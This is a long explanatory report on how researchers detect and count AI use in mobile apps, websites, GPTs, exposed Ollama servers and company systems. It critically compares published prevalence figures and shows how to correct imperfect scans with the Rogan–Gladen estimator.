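Traffic analysis means running an app and recording what it sends and receives over the network. It can find AI on remote servers that static analysis of the app package misses. Recorded traffic is also stronger evidence than an AI library or web address in the code, because it shows that the app contacted the service. But traffic analysis covers only the features that someone opens during the test, and a relay server can hide the AI provider.

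### Recording and recognising a request

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether Lumenbook, the hypothetical photo app, uses cloud AI. Most apps encrypt their traffic with TLS, the standard protocol for secure connections. Copying the data as it leaves the phone would therefore show where it is going but not what it contains.

According to *mopri* (2026), a paper on analysing mobile apps, analysts usually solve this by routing the traffic through a proxy, a computer between the phone and the internet. The analyst installs a digital certificate so that the app accepts the proxy as the real server. The proxy decrypts each message, records it and passes it on. The analyst then opens Lumenbook, asks for a caption and looks for that request in the recording.

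An analyst can sometimes recognise AI from the address that receives the app's request or from the form of the reply. Replies from language models often include the model's name and the number of tokens in the request and the answer. The next table shows what the analyst would see.

| How Lumenbook gets a caption | Address in the traffic | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| From a model on the phone | None | None |
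| Directly from an AI provider | The provider's | Caption, model name, token counts |
| Through a relay server that passes on the full reply | The developer's | Caption, model name, token counts |
| Through a relay server that passes on only the caption | The developer's | Caption |

Checking an app's traffic against a list of AI providers' addresses would find only requests sent directly to a provider. Checking the replies as well would also reveal a relay server that passes on the provider's full reply, but not one that returns only a caption.

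A model name in a reply is good evidence that the app uses AI, but weaker evidence of which model it uses. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), a study of relays for AI services, assumes that a relay's operator can change the model and report a different model name or token count. An operator could also switch models for only some requests. An investigator looking for every app that uses a faulty model should therefore treat these names as leads to check.

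Model names and token counts are also typical of language models, not of AI systems in general. A shopping app's recommendation system may return only a list of products, which a fixed rule could equally have produced.

### Screening 1,092 iPhone apps

Gao and colleagues did a lot of work on their iPhone study before recording any traffic. In October 2025 they searched Apple's US store for model names such as "Claude", functions such as "AI writer", and combinations of the two. The searches returned 38,520 results, covering 5,619 different apps.

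Apple requires a person to sign in when installing an app, so the researchers could not automate the downloads. They randomly sampled 1,092 apps and hired six computer science students to try them on iPhones.

| Result | Apps | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Would not download | 45 | 4.1% |
| Would not install, or crashed on opening | 63 | 5.8% |
| Blocked by a paywall, registration or similar barrier | 318 | 29.1% |
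| Usable, but showed no language-model feature | 222 | 20.3% |
| Showed a working language-model feature | 444 | 40.7% |

Two-thirds of the 666 usable apps had a working language-model feature, but the researchers could not test the other 426 apps in the sample. The share for the whole sample could therefore be anywhere from 41%, if none of the untested apps had such a feature, to 80%, if all of them did. The reported margin of error of 3.5 percentage points covers only chance in drawing the sample. Many of the untested apps may well have AI, since developers often put AI features that cost them money behind a paywall.

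The students may also have missed features in some of the 222 apps, because they had little time for their standard routine of visiting every visible screen, tapping buttons and entering text. Each student had at most 30 paid hours to check 364 apps, or just under five minutes per app on average, including the download. Two students tried each app and disagreed about only 46 of the 1,092, but both could have missed the same feature because they followed the same routine.

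### Direct calls and relay servers

The researchers next recorded the traffic of the 444 apps. A tester opened each app's AI feature and sent a prepared prompt, and software saved the requests containing the prompt and the replies. The researchers identified AI traffic in 421 apps. About 66 called an AI provider directly, while 355 went through relay servers.

A list of provider addresses would therefore have missed 84% of the apps with identified AI traffic. Of 60 apps with direct calls that Gao and colleagues sorted by provider, 42 used OpenAI, seven used Google's Gemini, and the other 11 used eight smaller services. A list with only OpenAI and Google addresses would have matched the 49 apps that used those two providers, about 12% of the 421.

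Adding the relays' own addresses to the list would not solve the problem. Of the 222 relays the researchers classified by where they ran, 155 were on developers' own servers and 67 were on general cloud platforms such as Google's Firebase. Many apps use Firebase for purposes unrelated to AI, such as counting visitors, so a list that included it would wrongly flag them.

The study's totals need some caution because they seem to conflict. The paper identified AI in 421 apps, but it also reports that every attempt to intercept traffic failed for 85 of the 444 apps, which would leave at most 359 with readable traffic. The main conclusion holds even if all 85 were wrongly counted as relays, because there would still be 270 relays and 66 direct calls, and an address list would miss 80% of those apps.

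The students excluded apps that require users to supply their own key (a code that identifies a paying customer) for an AI provider. Many of these apps probably call the provider directly, so relays may be slightly less common among all AI apps than in the sample. But the 355 also leave out any relay that removed both the model name and the token counts from its replies, so the sample could undercount relays.

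The ratio also applies only to apps that turned up in searches for AI. A bank that adds a chatbot to an existing app may be more or less likely to use a relay than the developer of a small writing assistant.

Developers have good security reasons to use relays, even if they have no wish to hide AI. AI providers recommend relays because they let the developer keep the key on a server instead of in the app. Gao and colleagues, who mainly studied security, found that many of the apps did not adequately protect their access to AI services. As developers follow the providers' advice, direct calls will probably become rarer and address lists less useful.

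An app that relays AI requests through its own servers can still accidentally reveal which models it uses. In *What's On Your Mind?*, a study of mental-health apps, Georgiou, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that one such app downloaded a file naming its models. An analyst who checked only the requests for AI answers would have missed this file.

### Why one scan found both 18% and 2%

NowSecure, which sells security testing for apps, scanned 183,000 mobile apps in 2025 and reported that 33,396 (18%) used AI and 3,541 (about 2%) sent data to AI services. The company does not explain in its summary how it detected AI. NowSecure's *Learn where AI is hiding in your mobile apps* lists the evidence its product looks for, which includes model files, AI libraries, keys and the web addresses of AI services.

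Both percentages can be correct because they measure different things. In an invented set of 1,000 apps with the same proportions, 180 would contain signs of AI:

- 70 run a model on the phone and send nothing to an AI service.
- 30 contain an AI library that they never use.
- 40 use relay servers.
- 20 have a cloud AI feature that the test never opened.
- 20 send data to a recognisable AI service during the test.

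Here, 18% is too high as a measure of actual use because it includes the 30 apps with an unused library, and 2% is too low as a measure of cloud AI because 80 of the apps (8%) can send data to a model on a server. The real proportions are unknown, so nobody can use this breakdown to correct the company's figures.

In April 2026, NowSecure (2026) announced that 53% of 50,000 apps "contain AI components". The company did not say in the announcement how it selected the apps or what it counted as a component. Either could differ from the 2025 scan, so the higher figure does not show that the use of AI nearly tripled in a year.

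The company also states on its undated product page that 25% of apps send data to AI services such as ChatGPT and Claude, more than ten times the 2% from its own scan. NowSecure's *Over Half of All Mobile Apps Send Your Data to AI*, also undated, gives no basis for its title, which appears to confuse apps that contain AI with apps that send data to it. In the 2025 scan, about nine times as many apps contained AI as sent data to it. NowSecure sells tools for finding hidden AI, so it has a commercial interest in high numbers. The 2025 figures are more useful than the later ones because they give both measures for the same set of apps.

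### The cost of using every app

The six students in the iPhone study earned $10 an hour for up to 30 hours each, so the screening cost at most $1,800, or about $1.65 per app. That is cheap for a sample, but screening the 178,637 apps in Obelisk Club's count of store listings at the same rate would take about 29,000 hours, or nearly 15 years of full-time work for one person. Testers would then need more time to record the traffic and to repeat the work as apps changed.

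*Decoding What iOS Location Services Send to Apple* (2026) reports that researchers conducting large studies typically install each app, run it briefly without any user interaction and record what it sends. This saves time when studying thousands of apps, and it can work for advertising and tracking services, which often start when the app opens. It would miss Lumenbook's captions, because the app contacts the AI provider only after a user selects a photo.

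AI agents that operate a phone's screen are a possible compromise. *Okara* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used them on 37,349 Android apps to look for flaws in how apps check security certificates. In a trial on 100 popular apps, it compared several automated methods with a researcher who carried out 50 actions in each app.

| Method | Share of the researcher's servers reached | Average time per app |
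|---|---|---|
| Random tapping | 47% | 95 seconds |
| Small model trained to operate screens | 54% | 5.6 minutes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model | 59% | 17 minutes |

Gemini took more than ten times as long as random tapping but reached only 12 percentage points more of the servers. The gap in servers reached could be larger for AI features, which often require typing a sensible question or uploading a suitable picture, but the trial did not measure this. The trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, and current models would probably do better.

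Human testing was also incomplete. About 44% of the servers Gemini reached had not appeared in the researcher's session. Some may have been advertising servers that change between sessions, but others probably belonged to features the researcher had not opened.

### Features that nobody triggers

Longer tests do not necessarily find more. *AVP-Inspect* (2026) describes an automated tool for testing apps on the Apple Vision Pro headset. The researchers ran three apps for an hour each, and at least 95% of the distinct requests appeared within the first 20 minutes. In one app, the tool kept clicking for the full hour but found nothing new after minute 21 because it had run out of features it could reach. More time would not have got it past a paywall or other barrier.

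Login barriers are a particular problem for apps that people get through an employer or a clinic. Of the 25 mental-health apps in the study by Georgiou and colleagues, five required an access code from an organisation, so the researchers could record only what happened before login. NowSecure's *New functionality solves entrenched testing challenges*, which promotes a tool for automating logins, claims that even ordinary ones are difficult enough that security teams have settled for basic static analysis.

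Some apps are also too large to explore fully. *Mobile App Analysis in the New Era* gives the example of WeChat, a Chinese "super-app" that combines messaging, payments and shopping. Such apps host millions of smaller apps, and a tester who used WeChat's main features for an hour would see almost none of them.

The same survey describes tools that let developers deliver new code to an installed app without another store review. Apple and Google restrict this, but some developers do it anyway. A recording therefore shows only how an app behaved on one day, for one account and in one place. If Lumenbook's developer offers AI captions only to some users, a tester whose account lacks them could record no caption traffic.

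A recorded request to an AI service shows that the app used AI at least once, but the absence of one doesn't show that the app has no AI, because the tester may not have found the feature. An inventory based on traffic should therefore report how long each test lasted, which features the tester used and whether they could log in.

### Apps that resist interception

Some apps reject the analyst's proxy, most commonly through certificate pinning, in which the app accepts only a particular certificate from its developer's server. An analyst can sometimes modify the app to remove this check, but according to *mopri*, the modified app may be unstable.

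In the iPhone study, 143 of the 444 apps (32%) resisted interception. The most common obstacle was that an app ignored the phone's proxy settings, and for 59 apps this was the only obstacle. Some developers may not have intended this, because certain Apple networking tools ignore those settings by default. Gao and colleagues recovered the traffic of 48 of these 59 apps by redirecting all of the phone's data through a virtual private network (VPN). They recovered traffic from only three of the 43 apps that combined several obstacles.

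Resistance to decryption varies widely between groups of apps. Georgiou and colleagues could decrypt the traffic of only eight of the 20 mental-health apps they were able to use fully. *AVP-Inspect* decrypted every connection it intercepted from the Vision Pro apps it studied, which contacted 336 different servers. Neither rate is safe to apply to a whole app store.

When decryption fails, an analyst can usually still see the name of the server the app contacts. That name is enough to identify a direct call to OpenAI, but the analyst can't check a relay's reply for a model name or token count. Apps that resist interception therefore make relays look rarer than they are.

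Analysts may eventually be able to recognise AI without decrypting traffic, because encrypted traffic still reveals details such as the size and timing of each packet. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) used such details from 60,000 exchanges with language models to identify which of ten models was answering, with 97.7% balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for each model). But the test included only language-model traffic. A census would first have to distinguish that traffic from video, messages and other ordinary traffic, even when a relay has changed the size or timing of the packets.

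### Legal limits on testing

Even when a test is technically possible, the app's terms of service may forbid it. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate phone apps, lists violating these terms as a possible misuse of the technology. Its researchers used test accounts on devices they controlled, and their system has no way to bypass logins, payments or access controls. An inventory that followed the same rules would leave out many features behind paywalls.

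Yang and colleagues also tested only on their own devices and did not intercept real users' data. This protects users' privacy, but laws on computer misuse and copyright may still restrict modifying an app or defeating its protections. These laws differ between countries, so a team in one country may not be able to lawfully repeat a count made in another.

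## Which AI uses leave no trace in an app, and what other records cover them?

Even an analyst who could lawfully open every app package and test every feature would miss some AI. The model may belong to the phone's operating system, run on a company's servers, or be part of a chatbot, website or office system that no app store lists. Other records cover some of this AI, but most count something other than products, such as internet addresses, moderation decisions or businesses.

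### Models that belong to the operating system

Suppose Lumenbook, the hypothetical photo app, gets its captions from the model that comes with the phone. With no model file in the package and no network traffic, the only trace would be the code that calls the system.

On Android, a call to the generative functions of AICore, the service that runs Gemini Nano, is fairly good evidence that the app can use the model. The equivalent code on an iPhone is weaker evidence, because the same interface also reaches outside models. Apple's *Foundation Models*, the documentation for that interface, lists a separate entitlement (a permission attached to an app) for Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for running larger models on its own servers. Finding this entitlement would show that the developer had permission to use Apple's servers, but not whether the app ever used them.

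Small developers have a strong reason to use these servers, because Apple lets members of its small-business programme use its cloud models for free if their apps have had fewer than two million first-time downloads. An inventory of the most popular apps would leave out many of these developers.

The result of a test can also depend on the phone. Google lets developers send a request to a larger Gemini model in the cloud when Gemini Nano is unavailable on the user's device. A tester with a recent phone might therefore record no AI traffic from Lumenbook, while one with an older phone might record a request to Google. Apple's models work only on devices that support Apple Intelligence, so a feature that uses them might not appear on an older iPhone. An inventory should report which phones the testers used.

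Some of this AI doesn't belong to any app. Microsoft's Recall takes snapshots of a Windows user's screen and makes them searchable, so a list of every program installed on the computer could still omit it. Similarly, developers can describe their app's content and functions in a standard format that Siri can use, and Apple says these apps benefit automatically when the system improves. Lumenbook could therefore become searchable through Siri without containing any AI of its own. Counting Siri once and leaving Lumenbook out seems most sensible, but the people compiling an inventory have to state their choice.

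The best record of system-provided AI would be the operating system's count of which apps call the model and how often. Google says that AICore stores no record of inputs or outputs after it processes a request. This protects users' privacy, but the system could count calls without storing inputs or outputs.

Public documents are a poor substitute. In *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, Chung and Badhe (2026) used only public documentation to assess four systems: Apple's on-device model, Private Cloud Compute, AICore with Gemini Nano, and Recall. For all four, they could not determine whether the system adequately controls its use of other tools and remote services and tells users about it. Both work for Google, but they reached the same conclusion about Google's system as about the others. They also propose a log that would record when a device sends data to a new recipient, without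 recording the data itself, but they have not collected any such logs.

### Ranking, pricing and moderation on a company's servers

A social media app receives a list of posts, a shopping app receives a price, and a video app stops showing a clip that moderators have removed. In each case, a trained model or a fixed rule on the company's servers could produce the same data, so the data may contain no sign of AI. There may also be no outside AI provider to identify, unlike in apps that reach a provider through a relay server, which hides the provider's identity.

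Outsiders often learn about this AI only because someone at the company mentions it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) quotes Elon Musk's statement that the AI model Grok would "read every post and watch every video", more than 100 million a day, to match users with content. Even at that scale, the app on a user's phone would need no new code. Musk was talking about the future, so his statement does not show that the system ever ran as he described.

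Testers can create accounts with different viewing histories and compare their feeds. If the feeds differ, the company personalises them, but not necessarily with AI, because a simple rule such as "show more from accounts this person follows" could have the same effect.

Some laws require more direct records. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms above a certain size send their moderation decisions to a public database and state whether they used automated means to find the content or make the decision. Since November 2025, New York State has required sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price.

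Both records include some systems that aren't AI and miss some that are. A filter that blocks a list of banned words is automated, and a pricing formula that an employee wrote is an algorithm, but neither is necessarily AI. The New York rule doesn't cover a trained model that sets the same price for everyone without using personal data. The moderation database also counts decisions instead of systems, so one model that removes a million posts generates a million entries. This makes the database more useful for measuring exposure than for counting AI products.

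### Websites and browser extensions

People can use AI on a website without installing anything, so app stores have no record of it. Researchers can study websites with a crawler, a program that visits many pages and saves their code and the requests they make. A crawler could detect a customer-service chatbot from a known supplier by the address of its script. It would usually miss a chatbot that appears only after login, and it could not detect a model running on the website's own server.

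A crawl also needs a list of sites to visit. A list of the most popular sites gives a different share of sites that use AI than a list of all registered web addresses, many of which lead to empty pages. Websites also have no standard way to declare that they use AI.

Browser extensions are easier to count because browser makers run stores for them. Researchers can download each extension and examine its code, as they do with Android apps. They can also read its manifest, which lists the websites the extension may access. An extension that summarises web pages might request access to every site.

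A relay server can hide the AI in a browser extension, as it can in an app. A store scan also misses extensions that companies install directly on employees' computers. The scan can't show which pages people use an extension on, so a bank with no AI on its website may not know that some customers have an AI assistant reading their account pages.

### Assistants built inside chatbot platforms

OpenAI lets users build their own versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, by writing instructions and adding files or connections to outside services. Without writing any code, someone could make a GPT that helps people write CVs. An app inventory counts this GPT and millions of others as a single app, ChatGPT.

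Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, in *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, studied GPTs that send data to outside services. OpenAI's store displays only a selection of GPTs and has no complete index, so the researchers combined links they collected from an unofficial directory in April 2024 with a collection from other researchers.

| Stage | GPTs |
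|---|---|
| Estimated total | More than 3,000,000 |
| In the combined collection | 343,122 |
| Connected to at least one outside service | 8,192 |
| With usable details of the data they send | 5,286 |

The combined collection covers at most about 11% of the estimated total. About 90% of the GPTs in its smaller source list were also in the larger one, which suggests that both lists came from similar public links. Carrillo and colleagues consider the collection representative, but GPTs that nobody had shared publicly would be missing from both lists.

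Each connection to an outside service has a public description of the data fields it can send, such as an email address or a search term. The researchers trained a model to classify 44,102 of these fields, and it labelled 15,392 (35%) as personal or sensitive. This definition is broad and includes 2,568 fields for web addresses and 2,493 for the user's language. Without those two categories, the share is about 23%. The largest category is the 5,083 fields that could carry a user's whole message or conversation.

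The team checked whether the descriptions were accurate by setting up three services of its own, connecting GPTs to them and recording what arrived. The check was important because some creators seemed to misunderstand what ChatGPT does. One had used a field's description to ask ChatGPT to remove names and other sensitive details before sending the text. The researchers found that ChatGPT does not remove them and still sends full conversations.

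For 2,004 GPTs (38%), the privacy policy was missing, was inaccessible or did not mention the data in question, and for another 2,258 (43%) it was incomplete or vague. Only 792 (15%) had a policy that covered everything, and most of these seem to have qualified because they sent no personal data and so had nothing to disclose. In the breakdown by type of data, complete disclosure of personal data appears only 42 times.

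Exposure is easier to measure for GPTs than for ordinary apps because researchers could obtain the number of conversations each GPT had held. GPTs that could send CV data had held 972,649 conversations in total, compared with 8,258 for those that could send medical histories. These counts include conversations in which the user gave no such data.

Many GPTs connect to services such as Zapier, which can pass a single request on to several other companies. The GPT's description shows only the first recipient, so the data is harder to follow after that. The study also excludes the 98% of collected GPTs with no outside connection, whose data stays with OpenAI. Its main data is more than two years old.

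### Models on private servers

Anyone with a suitable computer can download an open-weight model and run it without an AI provider. Ollama, one of the most popular programs for doing this, normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but some common installation methods open it to the internet. It has no built-in login, so anyone who finds an open server can list its models and use them.

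Researchers count these servers by contacting internet addresses and checking for Ollama's characteristic reply. For *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues did this daily for a year across all IPv4 addresses, the older and more common type. They asked each server that replied for its software version and list of models.

In the latest published count, the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers on November 10, 2026, according to Cornelißen's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026). Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) gives a figure close to Rapid7's, while SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* gives a much higher total that is widely quoted.

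| Count | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Cornelißen, on Rapid7's scan | Open servers on November 10, 2026 | 7,675 |
| Censys | Public servers, September 2025 | About 10,600 |
| Xu and colleagues | Addresses that replied on February 13, 2026 | 16,059 |
| Xu and colleagues | All addresses that replied during the year | 152,137 |
| SentinelLABS | All servers seen over repeated scans | 175,108 |

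The two largest figures are cumulative. Xu and colleagues saw 26% of their addresses on only one day, and about 775 new addresses appeared on an average day while 761 disappeared. A server whose internet address changes every week would add 52 to the annual total. The daily figures are the right ones for estimating how many servers are open at one time.

The scans seem to have reached different sets of servers, so the daily figures don't show a fall from 16,059 to 7,675 in 2026. Germany had the most servers in Rapid7's count, with 17% of the total, ahead of China with 15%. In the year-long study, China accounted for 29% of daily observations and Germany for 9%. Scanning methods also differ. Xu and colleagues checked only Ollama's default port (the numbered channel on which a program receives requests), but Censys found that more than 25% of Ollama servers used another one. If the same share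 did so in February 2026, the real total that day was at least 21,000.

All of these counts cover only servers left open, usually by mistake. A properly protected server does not respond to outside scans, so nobody can infer the number of private AI servers from the number of exposed ones. The scans also reveal little about who runs the exposed servers. Only 43% of the addresses in the year-long study had a registered name, and about half of those names did not lead back to the same address. If Lumenbook's developer ran an exposed model, the scan would probably show a hosting company's address and nothing about Lumenbook.

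An investigator looking for a faulty model could find it listed on a server whose owner never installed it. Rapid7 found signs of outside access on 4,209 (55%) of the 7,675 servers it examined. On 1,817 of them, the list of models included some loaded from an unnamed internet address.

Wider scans may also count software that people use without AI. In *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*, Sabin (2026) reported for Axios that Censys found nearly 268,000 internet-facing systems running 44 AI-related products in July 2026, up from about 164,000 the previous October. Nearly 114,000 of them (43%) ran n8n, a tool for automating office tasks. It can connect to AI agents, but people can also use it just to copy entries from a web form into a spreadsheet.

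### AI used only inside a company

A bank might use a language model to summarise loan applications for its staff. The loan decisions affect customers, who never use the software themselves. Kwon and Casper point out that a product on sale leaves evidence whether or not the company cooperates, including user reports, press coverage and researchers' tests. AI that a company uses only internally leaves none of these, so outsiders depend on what the company chooses to disclose or has to disclose.

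Existing disclosure laws cover only a small part of these uses. As of January 2026, according to Kwon and Casper, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act required developers of the most advanced models to submit confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Regulators have no independent way to verify these summaries. New York also requires these developers to register, but not to list their internal systems. A regulator would not learn about the bank's loan summaries through either law. The EU's AI Act is broader because it can apply to systems that an organisation puts into service for its own use, but its public database will cover few of them.

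Companies' own lists of the AI systems they use are a possible source, and the international standard ISO 42001 expects organisations that adopt it to keep one. But *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) argues that these lists are always incomplete, because programmers can add a model to a product with a single request to a provider and never tell the compliance department. The paper proposes building the list from monitoring logs instead. Many companies already use services such as LangSmith and Datadog to record which model a program called, how long the call took and what it cost. Software could search these records daily and add any AI system missing from the list.

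This should find systems that staff forgot to declare, but only if programmers had connected those systems to the monitoring service. An employee's use of a personal AI account would probably appear in neither the list nor the logs. The proposal is mainly conceptual, and several of its authors work for companies that sell technology or consulting services. Even a complete list would stay inside the company unless a regulator or customer could demand it.

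### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. Its main purpose is security. When somebody discovers a flaw in a component, companies can search their lists to find which products contain it. An investigator tracing a faulty AI model needs the same kind of search.

The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for AI. In SPDX 3.0, a file that follows the AI rules must list each model's supplier, version, release date, download location and main purpose. Information about training, known limitations, energy use and safety risks is optional. CycloneDX lets a developer attach a "model card", a structured description of a model and its performance, but doesn't require one.

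These requirements apply only to developers who choose to use the formats. The nearest legal requirement is in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from December 2027. The Act requires makers of software and connected devices to draw up a bill of materials covering at least their product's top-level components. It does not require the AI fields, and manufacturers don't have to publish the list, although authorities can ask for it.

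A bill of materials would work best for a model inside Lumenbook's package, because that model is clearly a component. If Lumenbook instead sent pictures to an AI provider, the list might include only the provider's SDK, or nothing if the developer had written the request code by hand. A model bundled inside another company's SDK would appear only under the SDK's name unless the supplier had also declared the model.

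### Model providers' records

An AI provider has to bill its customers, so it records which accounts call its models and how much they use them. These records cover any relay server, website or internal system whose requests reach the provider. They are probably the most complete records of generative AI use.

Providers publish mostly totals and patterns of use. Anthropic's Economic Index reports what kinds of tasks people use Claude for and how use varies between places, without naming customers. A 2025 study by OpenAI and outside economists described what people do with ChatGPT, but it covered consumer accounts, not the apps businesses build on OpenAI's models. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers' models, publishes a ranking of individual apps by the number of tokens they use. The ranking includes only apps that identify themselves and counts only their traffic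 through OpenRouter.

Access to billing records would not directly produce a list of products, because one account may serve ten apps and one app may use several accounts. If a developer buys access to a model through a cloud company, the model's maker might see only the cloud company's total. Providers also depend on customers to tell them what a model is used for. Models that people download and run themselves generate no bills.

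### Usage panels and official surveys

Market-research firms recruit panels of people who let software record the apps and websites they use. From these records, the firms can estimate how many people open ChatGPT in a week, including through a browser. But the records can be used to measure AI use only in products that the firm already knows contain AI. For example, they would include an hour spent in a video app without showing that a trained model had chosen the videos.

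Official surveys have larger and more carefully chosen samples. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Respondents say whether their business uses any of the technologies on a list, rather than whether it uses "AI". The list includes technologies that analyse written language, recognise speech, generate text or images, or identify objects in pictures.

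Small changes in the wording of a survey question can have large effects on the results. The US Census Bureau used to ask businesses whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In late 2025 it began asking about AI in any business function, and the reported share rose sharply. A firm that used AI only to draft emails with a chatbot could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one without changing how it used AI.

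The 20% figure is a share of businesses, so it cannot be converted into a number of AI products. A thousand firms that all use Microsoft Copilot add a thousand to the survey's count but only one to a product inventory. Respondents also cannot report AI that they don't recognise.

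## How many apps use AI, and how can an incomplete count be corrected?

Published estimates of the share of apps that use AI range from under 1% to more than half, and none measures actual use across a whole store. The table compares five of these estimates. Its 18% figure comes from a scan by the app-testing company NowSecure (2025), and its 47% figure comes from a study of user reviews, Kraishan's *The AI Invisibility Effect* (2026).

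| Share | Source | Apps and date | What counted as AI | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | Li and colleagues | 7,259,232 archived Android apps, about 2022 | An AI-related term in the app's files | Keyword search of unpacked apps |
| 9.8% | Obelisk Club | 178,637 apps in Apple's top charts, autumn 2026 | A mention of AI in the name or the start of the description | Keyword search of store listings |
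| 18% | NowSecure | 183,000 mobile apps, 2025 | Not defined | Automated scan, details not given |
| 36% | Liu and colleagues | 3,819 Android apps from 2019 to 2023 whose descriptions suggested AI | At least one AI component | Language model judging the names in unpacked apps |
| 47% | Kraishan | 422 popular free apps, January 2024 to January 2025 | Features such as recommendations, language processing or generative AI | Descriptions, release notes and news reports |

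All five figures could be correct, because they describe different groups of apps and use different definitions. A banking app that reads cards with a trained model but never advertises AI could count towards the 18% but not the 9.8%. A writing assistant that advertises AI but reaches it through a relay server could count towards only the 9.8%.

The choice of apps affects the estimate most. The 0.8% is a share of AndroZoo, an archive that keeps apps after stores have dropped them. When Liu and colleagues checked, only about 2.3 million of its 23.3 million entries led to an app still on Google Play, although some of the others may be older versions of the same apps.

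The 36% applies only to apps whose descriptions suggested AI. If 36% of all 15,517 such apps on Google Play contain an AI component, about 5,550 apps do, or 0.24% of the store. This lower figure omits apps that use AI without suggesting it in their descriptions, so it is no better than 36% as an estimate of prevalence.

### Where the 47% comes from

Kraishan wanted to compare reviews of apps with and without AI. Kraishan started with the top 500 free apps in Apple's and Google's stores and kept those that had stayed in the charts for three months, were available in both stores and had at least 1,000 reviews. Kraishan then identified 200 apps with AI, using descriptions, release notes, news reports and developers' announcements. The other 222 were controls, which showed no evidence of AI and resembled the AI apps in category, number of users and release date.

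The 47.4% is 200 AI apps divided by a sample of 422, so it depends on how many controls Kraishan chose. With 400 controls, the same 200 AI apps would have made up a third of the sample. Similarly, a medical researcher who compares 200 patients with 222 healthy people can't conclude that 47% of the population is ill.

Kraishan nevertheless treats the figure as the prevalence of AI in apps, writing that "nearly half of apps used AI" and contrasting this in the abstract with the 11.9% of reviews that mentioned AI. A journalist who relies on the abstract could easily repeat the mistake.

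The 47.4% figure would be a real share if only 422 apps met the criteria and Kraishan used them all, which could be what Kraishan means by calling the controls the "remaining" apps. It would then describe a small group of very popular free apps. But Kraishan does not report how many apps met the criteria before matching, so readers can't tell. Some of the controls may also use unannounced AI, such as a trained model that ranks products on a shopping app's servers.

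The contrast with the 11.9% is also misleading, because that figure includes reviews of the controls. About 24% of reviews of AI apps mentioned AI, compared with 0.8% of reviews of the controls. Reviewers who don't mention AI may still know that an app uses it. For example, someone who complains about the price of a photo app may know how it edits pictures. Kraishan recommends interviews or diary studies to find out whether users are aware of the AI.

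Some of the paper's other numbers conflict. Kraishan reports collecting at most 1,000 reviews per app, but the total of 1,484,633 reviews is more than the 844,000 possible even if that limit applied separately in each store. AI apps have a lower average rating than the controls in the main comparison (3.28 stars against 3.87), but a higher one when the results by category are weighted by their numbers of reviews (about 3.71 against 3.30). These conflicts don't change the 47.4%, but they are a reason to be cautious about the paper's conclusions on what users think of AI.

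### Correcting for missed apps and false alarms

A scan that misses some apps that use AI and wrongly flags some that don't will give the wrong share of apps using AI. Anyone who knows how often the scan makes each error can correct that share.

The flagged apps include the AI apps that the scan catches and the false alarms among all the other apps. If *p* is the true prevalence, then:

flagged share = *p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

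Solving for *p* gives:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to correct the results of imperfect medical tests. In the invented store at the start, a method with 70% recall and 95% specificity flagged 18% of apps. The estimator gives 0.13 / 0.65, or 20%, which was the true prevalence.

NowSecure also flagged 18% of apps, but it gives neither recall nor specificity for its scan. Suppose that the scan finds half of all AI apps and correctly leaves 98% of the others alone:

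(0.18 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.16 / 0.48 ≈ 33%

Of 1,000 apps, about 333 would use AI. The scan would find 167 of them and wrongly flag 13 of the other 667, for a total of 180 flagged apps.

The 33% estimate is only as accurate as the two assumptions behind it. The next table gives the corrected prevalence for other assumed values, with the flagged share held at 18%.

| | Specificity 100% | Specificity 98% | Specificity 95% | Specificity 90% |
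|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recall 50%** | 36% | 33% | 29% | 20% |
| **Recall 70%** | 26% | 24% | 20% | 13% |
| **Recall 90%** | 20% | 18% | 15% | 10% |

The same scan result is therefore compatible with a true share anywhere from 10% to 36%, and a lower recall would widen this range. If a company publishes a flagged share without its error rates, readers cannot tell where in the range the true share lies.

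#### Impossible results

The formula can also show that an assumption is wrong. Li and colleagues flagged 0.78% of their archived apps. Their tool had a recall of 84% in their own test. With an assumed specificity of 99%, the formula gives:

(0.0078 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.84 + 0.99 − 1) = −0.0022 / 0.83 ≈ −0.3%

A specificity of 99% would imply that a negative share of apps use AI, which is impossible. At that specificity, the tool would have wrongly flagged about 72,600 apps even if none of the 7.26 million used AI, but it flagged only 56,682. Its true specificity must therefore be at least 99.2%, and false alarms alone could explain the whole count.

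The tool raised no false alarms on 225 apps without AI, but that sample is too small to show that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. Showing that with 95% confidence would have required about 3,000 such apps and no mistakes.

NowSecure later announced that 53% of 50,000 apps contain AI components, which creates the opposite problem. With a recall of 50% and a specificity of 98%, the corrected prevalence would be 106%, which is impossible. If the scan rarely flags apps without AI, its recall must be at least 53%, because the share of all apps it flags can't exceed the share of AI apps it flags.

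When AI is rare, it is easier to check the flagged apps than to measure specificity. Multiplying the number of flagged apps by precision gives the number that really contain AI, and dividing that by recall adds the ones the tool missed:

true prevalence = flagged share × precision / recall

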